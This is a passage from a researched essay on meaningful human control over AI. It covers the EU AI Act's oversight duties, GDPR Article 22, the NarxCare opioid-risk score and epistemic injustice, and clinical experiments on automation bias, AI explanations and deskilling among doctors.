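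This becomes harder as the system improves. Suppose a new version errs in only 20 of 1,000 cases, and Ben still corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct outputs. He now corrects 8 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 32. To reduce the total, he would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. An employer who keeps the same overseer and instructions after an upgrade may therefore end up with more errors than the system would make alone, even if the overseer reduced errors before.

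Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 40 errors that Ana corrects are missed cancers and the 45 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans, patients may be much better off with her. According to Sterz and colleagues, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, which depends on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

If Ana's mistakes are as serious as the system's, she is not an effective overseer. She can still be responsible for her decisions, and the system may still be under meaningful human control, since control does not guarantee good results. If she is attentive and well-meaning and her decisions take effect, what she lacks is epistemic access. She cannot discover this by studying her screen more closely, because her 45 mistaken decisions look the same to her as her 40 good ones. Somebody has to find out what happened in the cases she overruled and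 tell her. Experiments with clinicians measure both kinds of error and show how often real overseers resemble Ana.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Article lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compared the version of this list that the European Parliament approved in 2024 with their own conditions.

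| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
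| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Causal power and self-control |

Article 26(2) also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The list covers causal power well. On knowledge, it requires overseers to understand the system's limits but not its inner workings, which is close to Durán and Jongsma's position. Sterz and colleagues point out that it omits knowledge of the system's inputs, and an overseer who does not know what information the system received may be unable to judge its output.

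The list is weaker on self-control. Item (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues also object that the item covers only one psychological problem and omits others, such as exhaustion. A more direct remedy for overreliance is to have overseers form their own judgement before they see the system's output. None of the five items covers time, so a provider could supply everything on the list to an overseer who has 72 seconds for each case.

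The Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, since it regulates what people do and not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues note, however, that its heavy penalties give organisations a strong incentive to comply. Article 14 also leaves out the second part of the tracing condition. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but not that anyone recognise their own responsibility for what it does.

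The five items do not require anyone to count errors either, but the general requirement of effectiveness might. Sterz and colleagues read it as a minimum threshold: oversight measures must be capable of reducing risk. On that reading, a hospital's supplier could provide for all five items and still fall short if overseers like Ana predictably did more harm than good. Courts will have to decide what "effectively" means, and Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions as a guide.

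These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

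Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

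The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person just for appearances, since Article 22 does not specify how much that person has to do. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, even though the lender makes the final decision.

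The judgment comes close to the idea of a pseudo-option, because it considers how much the score influences the result and not only who signs the letter. But influence is an imperfect sign of whether a person has control. A bank employee who never departs from the score may be approving it without reading the file, or may be checking every file and finding that the score is right. To tell which, a court would need to know what the employee could see and how long she had. Article 22 and the judgment partly address causal power, but they set no standard for the employee's knowledge, self-control or intentions, and do not require her to recognise her own responsibility.

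The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer to the philosophers' vocabulary, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, but it lists none of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. A court could read causal power, epistemic access and perhaps self-control into the word "meaningful", but it would have more difficulty reading in fitting intentions or the awareness of responsibility that tracing requires.

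The Act also doesn't make meaningful involvement a general duty. An organisation can usually leave a decision entirely to a machine unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. It must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If April asked for human intervention, the company could send her case to Herbert. He would have the authority to change the result, but without the system's reasons or any record of where it tends to go wrong, he would be no better able to tell whether it had treated her unfairly.

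## What does meaningful control require of a clinician who uses AI?

When Herbert disagreed with the hiring system, he had only April's application and his own judgement to go on. A clinician who doubts a recommendation can usually examine the patient and ask questions. But this gives the clinician more control only if the findings can change what happens next.

### Proposals for medicine

In 2021, Matthias Braun and colleagues distinguished three kinds of hospital decision support system, which Salloch and Eriksen describe in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024). A conventional system takes data about a patient and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative system also gathers the data itself and enters the result in the patient's record. A fully automated system takes over part of the decision.

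*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes an account by Braun and colleagues in which control has three parts. The law should keep a person in the loop who can answer for the decision. Patients should have a say in who uses their data and for what. Clinicians should decide when to follow or depart from a recommendation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that this account is too general to show whether a particular clinician has control. A hospital could name a responsible doctor, let patients decide about their data and tell clinicians that the final decision is theirs, yet leave them no time to read the patient's notes.

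Other writers were vaguer. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 health-related publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the phrase "meaningful human control". Of these, 28 had only one or two paragraphs about it. The review found no stated purpose for the control in 124 of the 168 passages it analysed. Only eight publications mentioned tracking and tracing. Writers who specified who should be in control usually named clinicians (25 times), and seldom patients (five) or designers (four).

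Hille and colleagues propose dividing the work into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. For software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, designers enable control by giving radiologists a way to reject a finding, and legislators can enable it by requiring hospitals to allow time for this. Radiologists exercise control when they check a scan. Someone else then has to evaluate whether the radiologists could reject wrong findings and did so, and report back to the designers. Their review found very little about who should do this evaluation.

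Under this division, a clinician's responsibility can also begin before any patient is harmed. Hille and colleagues note that a surgeon may be to blame for an injury because she failed to supervise a robot properly, much as a pilot may be to blame for not checking the cockpit. They also warn that meaningful human control does not by itself make a system acceptable, since clinicians might have full control over a system that nobody should use on patients. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) uses the three-part division and argues that the EU's AI Act is necessary but not sufficient, because the Act deals with whether a system is safe to operate and doctors also have to decide what is best for the patient.

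### When is a physician free to decide?

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that physicians' freedom to decide is justified only as long as it serves patients. Physicians need discretion because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances. Patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none because the life in question is theirs, but physicians have no similar right to decide as they please. If software reliably led to better decisions for patients, physicians could not justifiably ignore it merely to protect their independence.

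Given the present limits of AI, the paper argues that physicians still need this freedom, and it sets three conditions for having it:

- **Information.** The physician knows enough to judge whether a recommendation suits this patient. The software may have learned from data that left out people like the patient, or it may lack a fact that nobody measured.
- **Competence.** The physician can combine the recommendation with other medical knowledge and with what the patient wants.
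- **Voluntariness.** The physician can depart from the recommendation when there is a good reason to.

A physician can meet the information condition without understanding how every recommendation came about. Competence matters when, for example, the software recommends one drug, the professional guideline recommends another, and the patient cares most about a side effect that counted for little in either recommendation. A physician who cannot weigh all this may leave the patient to choose between the two drugs.

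Information and competence overlap with what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The voluntariness condition places more emphasis than their account does on what happens to physicians after they make a decision. A hospital can be so short of staff that nobody has time to question the software, or can reward physicians financially for not questioning it. The paper also warns that recommendations may become "quasi-commands" if physicians fear legal trouble for ignoring them. It notes that nobody was proposing to require physicians to obey AI, but an American system for scoring patients shows how such a requirement can develop without anyone formally imposing it.

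### Why a patient's reasons have to reach the system

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio start from the point that a system cannot track, or respond to, a reason that never reaches any part of it. In medicine, patients' reasons are among those that matter, and patients know things that no test will show. A patient may be the only one who knows why she filled a prescription 100 miles from home, or which side effects she would accept in order to work. If nobody listens to her, the decision would be the same whatever she said, and the system is not tracking her reasons.

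Pozzi and Santoni de Sio are most concerned with cases in which this happens through epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished two forms in 2007. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. For example, a doctor might discount a woman's report of pain because the doctor thinks women exaggerate it. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make others understand their experience because their society lacks the concept for it. Fricker's example is a woman with postpartum depression at a time when medicine did not recognise the condition.

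Doubting a patient is not always unjust. People who misuse painkillers have a motive to hide it, so a doctor with good evidence of misuse may reasonably believe the patient less. Whether the doubt is unjust depends on how much credibility the patient deserves and, if the doctor relies on a score, on how good the score is.

### NarxCare

NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), is a platform for clinicians and pharmacists who handle prescriptions for opioids, which are strong painkillers that can be addictive. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the platform uses US states' records of controlled-drug prescriptions to generate "Narx Scores" and a separate rating of overdose risk. *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, a conference abstract, reports that the system covers records from 46 states.

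The abstract identifies two features as particularly important to the score: whether a patient has had three or more prescribers, and whether their prescriptions have overlapped for more than seven days within a month. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, citing Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), state that the score also uses a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and the distance travelled to a doctor or pharmacy. They acknowledge that the inputs are not fully public. Because the algorithms are proprietary, outsiders cannot readily confirm these additional inputs, and it is safer to treat them as alleged.

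A cancer patient may have three prescribers for good medical reasons: a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain specialist. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a 2021 study in which 20% of the patients flagged for apparent "doctor shopping", or visiting several doctors to obtain more drugs, had cancer. Having several prescribers may often go together with misuse without being evidence of it in a given patient.

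Their main example comes from WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis, which can cause severe pelvic pain, went to hospital in July 2020. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio recount that the hospital discharged her because of a high Narx Score without letting her explain her situation. It later emerged that her record included medication for her pet, which had contributed to the score.

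In WIRED's article, Appriss responds to critics who said its score penalises seriously ill patients. The company said its algorithm "focuses on rapid changes" in drug use and gives less weight to prescriptions that have long been stable. It also stressed that the score is not meant to determine anyone's treatment, which only a doctor can do. Giving less weight to stable prescriptions may help people with a long-standing illness, but not those whose prescriptions are changing quickly because they have just fallen ill, or those whose records are wrong. Leaving treatment decisions to doctors makes them the safeguard against such errors, so it matters whether they listen to patients like Kathryn and can act on what they hear.

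### Three constraints on what patients can contribute

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which a patient's reasons can fail to reach the system.

Under the objectification constraint, clinicians treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone who can tell them something. They consider scans, blood tests and prescription records but not the patient's own account. Kathryn's case is an example, because the hospital had a number about her and did not ask for the information that would have corrected it. Software can make this more common because it offers busy staff a seemingly objective substitute for a conversation. Better data would not fully solve the problem, since clinicians can learn some of what matters only by asking the patient.

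The capacity constraint affects patients who have been disbelieved so often that they lose confidence in what they know. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this to Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently from boys because they have absorbed what others expect of girls, not because of their biology. A patient may similarly come to doubt that her description of her pain is worth anything, and become less able to give a useful one.

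The self-silencing constraint affects patients who could give a full account but choose not to. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering," in which speakers limit their testimony to what they think the audience can understand. A patient who expects the doctor to care only about measurable symptoms might answer yes or no to each question and never mention that she can no longer lift her child. She may have learned to do this with other doctors, so even a sympathetic doctor could wrongly conclude that she has nothing to add.

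The evidence for objectification, the capacity constraint and self-silencing is uneven. Kathryn's story is a single documented example of objectification. For the capacity constraint, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite studies from 2014 and 2016 in which clinicians who saw worrying data often cut off communication with patients or did not tell them about it. These studies concerned prescription monitoring in general and recorded what clinicians did, not whether patients lost confidence. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio present self-silencing as a plausible effect of NarxCare and do not claim to have measured it.

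Epistemic injustice is only one way a patient's reasons might be missed. Whoever entered the pet's medication in Kathryn's record could have done so without prejudice. A patient's reasons may also be missed because the patient is unconscious or speaks a language nobody on the ward knows. Tracking fails in all these cases, but the remedies differ. An interpreter solves a language problem, whereas a clinician who distrusts chronic pain patients will go on discounting what they say however well they say it.

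### A free decision with a legal price

NarxCare is a decision-support tool and does not block prescriptions, so clinicians can still prescribe opioids when they believe a patient with a high score. But Oliva argues that states' monitoring programmes began as tools for law enforcement, and that police and prosecutors search the data for suspicious prescribers. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report her view that clinicians who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may lose their licence. In *Jennifer D. Oliva, JD., Discusses flaws in prescription drugs surveillance (PDMP)*, she doubts that clinicians' reliance on the scores is truly voluntary.

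Buonora and colleagues, writing about NarxCare in 2024, worried that fear of criminal liability could prevent clinicians from giving patients the care they judged best. In a 2017 interview study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying monitoring profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. The interviews do not show how much of this was due to legal fear rather than honest doubt about the patient. KFF Health News describes a patient who was waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement when, she recalled, a man told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Whatever his reasons, he presented the score as settling the matter.

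Legal liability normally encourages professionals to take responsibility for their decisions. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in this case it discourages them, because following the score is the legally safe choice. This goes beyond automation bias, because a doctor might follow the score even when certain that it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) distinguishes AI that supports a decision from AI that has "effective decision influence", which an advisory system can acquire if institutions make it hard to depart from its advice.

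Pozzi and Santoni de Sio consider this an injustice to clinicians too, since it stops their expertise from counting. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards and that imposing one sphere's standards on another is unjust. If managers or officials judge the scores by how far prescriptions fall, they apply a standard of efficiency where the standard should be the patient's well-being. Oliva points out that this measure ignores what happens to people who lose their medication, some of whom may turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves.

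### Which conditions fail?

Kathryn's case fails the tracking condition because neither the software nor the staff responded to her pain or her actual risk. If her pet had been healthy, her score would have been lower, although her own risk would have been the same. The score was based on past prescriptions, so it would not have changed if her pain had been twice as bad that evening. Tracking applies to the whole socio-technical system, so the software does not have to respond to pain by itself. A doctor who asked about her prescriptions, learned about the pet and gave her suitable treatment would have made the system responsive again.

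Turning away a woman because of her pet's medication does nothing to prevent addiction or overdose, so the system was not tracking the state's more distal reason for limiting prescriptions either. A programme that counts every avoided prescription as a success is tracking the number of prescriptions rather than the reason for reducing them.

Tracing probably fails as well. The company's engineers presumably understand the algorithm, but the company holds that treatment is the doctor's responsibility. Doctors accept this responsibility but cannot find out how the score works. The same division of knowledge and responsibility left a gap between the programmers and commanders of the autonomous weapon. Someone at the company or a state agency might have both, which would satisfy the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven originally stated it. For medicine, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio now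 also require the physician to have control. They hold that tracing responsibility to a lawmaker, for example, is not enough, because a lawmaker cannot answer for what happens between a doctor and a patient.

The physician's understanding is inadequate. In March 2022 the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022), which strongly supports prescription monitoring, had to write to the state for information about the parts of NarxCare that generate overdose and addiction risk scores. If addiction specialists lacked this information, an emergency doctor is unlikely to have had it. Oliva also says there is no evidence that the scores accurately identify patients who misuse drugs.

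Even a fairly accurate score would be easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 patients misuse opioids and a score flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse opioids | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not misuse opioids | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The score is right about 80% of patients who misuse opioids and 90% of those who do not. Yet 95 of the 135 patients it flags, or 70%, are not misusing opioids. A doctor who did not know this might take a high score as near proof of misuse rather than as a reason to ask more questions.

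Doctors still have some power to intervene. Prescribing against the score is a real option, because the patient would get the drug, but it carries a high personal risk for the doctor, and refusing has seemed safer. Pendo and Oliva (2024) may have found a way to change this. They argue that US laws against disability discrimination, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, allow patients to challenge discrimination that results from these algorithms. If courts agreed, turning a patient away because of a score alone would carry a legal risk too. A rule protecting doctors who record a good reason for departing from the score would also make their choice freer, without requiring patients to sue.

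### Should patients have control, or only a hearing?

Hille and colleagues think patients are entitled to some control, as do Pozzi and Santoni de Sio. Braun and colleagues suggested that patients could help manage their data. Salloch and Eriksen want patients to be "fellow workers" who help the clinician interpret the software's output, rather than only consenting to the result. They take the idea of fellow workers from Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant.

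A patient can be given a hearing without being given control. She can tell the clinician her reasons, but the clinician may decide that other reasons outweigh them. Control would let her settle the matter. Patients already have control over whether to accept a treatment, and the use of AI is no reason to take it away. Giving them control over their own risk score or over the prescription of an addictive drug would be harder to defend, because people are authorities on how much pain they are in and what they value, but not on how likely they are to become addicted.

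Calling patients controllers is also risky. A patient in severe pain in an emergency department cannot investigate an algorithm, and a hospital that described her as sharing control might blame her for not spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

But a hearing alone may achieve little. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that designers who consult patients often use what they learn for their own purposes, and that patients under the capacity or self-silencing constraint may not speak up even when invited. Kathryn needed more than a hearing but less than full control. She needed to know that a score had influenced the decision, to see the prescriptions the score was based on, and to have someone with the power to change the outcome correct any errors. This would have given her some control over the record and the procedure while leaving the medical judgement to the doctor.

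How much a clinician needs the patient's account depends on the decision. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio chose pain management because the patient's account is indispensable there, and they accept that testimony may play a smaller part in radiology, where the data come from an image. In-Mind's *Doctor, meet AI* draws a similar contrast between radiology and mental healthcare, where diagnosis depends considerably on what patients observe about themselves. But the need varies more between decisions than between specialties. A patient cannot help software find a tumour she cannot feel, but she may know about an old injury that explains a shadow on the scan, and once doctors have found a tumour, her wishes bear heavily on whether to operate. Most of the facts needed to read the scan are in the image, so control over that step depends more on the clinician noticing when the software has misread it than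 on listening to the patient.

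## Do clinicians in practice catch the AI's errors?

A radiologist can notice that software has misread a scan only if she looks carefully at the scan herself. Researchers test whether clinicians do this by giving them deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments use written cases or stored images, so mistakes hurt nobody and clinicians can't question the patient.

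### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

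Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect the other three cases, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

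These physicians had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, since they could ignore ChatGPT and use other resources, but they seem to have lacked epistemic access. Their training could teach them that language models make mistakes, but not which of the six recommendations were wrong. We cannot tell from the trial whether the training helped, because all the participants received it.

It also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own scores lower with flawed advice than with correct advice partly because the correct advice would have helped her. To find out whether wrong advice misleads people, researchers need to know how those people would have answered without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured this baseline and found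 that wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical documents and cites them, and judged whether the citations supported it, after which they could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

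In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%), so they were not following CORA blindly. But they kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

The numbers are small, and the physicians decided what counted as support, so those whom CORA had already partly persuaded may have judged its citations more generously. Still, the finding challenges the idea that overseers need only check the evidence. These physicians did look at the sources, but sometimes misread them or found sources that did seem to favour the wrong answer. Their epistemic access was poor even with more information on the screen.

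AI advice can also lead pathologists to abandon correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The 38 were about 7% of all assessments, but would be a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but when they did occur under it, the experts' estimates were further from the truth. This bears on self-control, because experts who lack time may be less able to limit the damage from bad advice.

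### Do experience and explanations protect clinicians?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated each one on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

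| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the mammograms themselves, so this is close to a pure case of automation bias. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was misleading. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday practice because the radiologists weren't using a real product.

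Experience gave better protection against the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a junior doctor provides the same check as a senior one, even if both have the same authority to reject a finding.

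Explanations of an AI's predictions did not clearly help clinicians catch its errors in a 2023 study. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether hospital patients had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and the biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

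An explanation gives an overseer epistemic access only if it lets her recognise when the model is wrong. Explanations may also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports on 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

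### When do clinicians and AI do better together?

Clinicians can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, not a significant difference. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

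Later results are better for physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to work out why their physicians did worse than CORA would have done alone.

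| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and the physicians, who had seen its answers, were right in 82.6%. They avoided about a third of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. Like Ana, the hypothetical overseer, they added more errors than they removed. They needed a better way to tell which answers to reject, and only telling them to be more sceptical could have increased the total number of errors.

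Comparisons based on written cases put clinicians at a disadvantage, because the doctor and the AI start with the same facts. In a real consultation, the doctor has to find out those facts and might learn something that never appears in a record. These comparisons also leave out decisions that depend on what the patient wants.

In other settings, people and AI together do outperform either alone. Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of several language models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians and the models tended to make different mistakes. But the researchers combined the answers statistically, so no physician had seen a model's answer before giving her own. The study therefore shows what independent judgement can add, but not that a doctor who reads the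 AI's answer first will add as much.

The division of work is simpler in colonoscopy, where software can mark a possible growth on the screen, but a doctor has to steer the camera, decide whether the mark is right and remove the growth. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers more than 17,000 procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.3% without. Most of the gain came from very small adenomas, and detection of advanced ones did not improve.

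Breast screening provides the strongest case for letting AI take over part of the work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. In results from 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and they did 44% fewer readings with AI. In results from 2026, cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

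A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The designers removed the second human reading where the risk appeared low, then checked what the new arrangement had missed. This is a good example of tracking at the level of the whole socio-technical system, because the system responded better to the reason for screening, which is to find cancers early, even with fewer human readings.

### Do clinicians lose the ability to work without AI?

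Overseers who could once spot a machine's errors may lose that ability through lack of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

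The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not tell whether busier doctors had hurried. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet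 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in the UK that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

Another figure from the study supports his caution. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies *with* AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the software, their detection rate with it on should have been about the same as before. This second drop was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that the patients or the working conditions had changed in a way the researchers did not measure.

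van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure they have inspected the whole bowel. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

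Two other studies found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas became better. This result directly challenges that of Budzyń and colleagues, who also studied doctors using AI for some patients and not for others. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss of skill.

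In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
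| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

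The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but the possibility matters for ability and tracing. A hospital that never measures its doctors' unaided performance cannot know whether they still have the ability their responsibility requires. Its managers will also find it harder than before 2025 to argue that nobody could have foreseen a decline.

### An experiment on control itself

Most of these studies measure accuracy and don't directly measure how much control the clinicians had. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) set out to study meaningful human control directly. Healthcare professionals worked with an artificial agent on a simulated triage task. They were short of time and lacked the resources to follow every medical guideline, so the team had to make moral choices about which patients to treat. The researchers tried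 three ways of dividing the work, each giving the agent a different amount of autonomy. The agent explained its decisions.

The professionals felt in control of the team's moral choices when they could soon see the consequences, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They said afterwards that the agent's explanations were useful, but they made little use of them during the task. The researchers thought time pressure or too much trust in the agent might be the reason.

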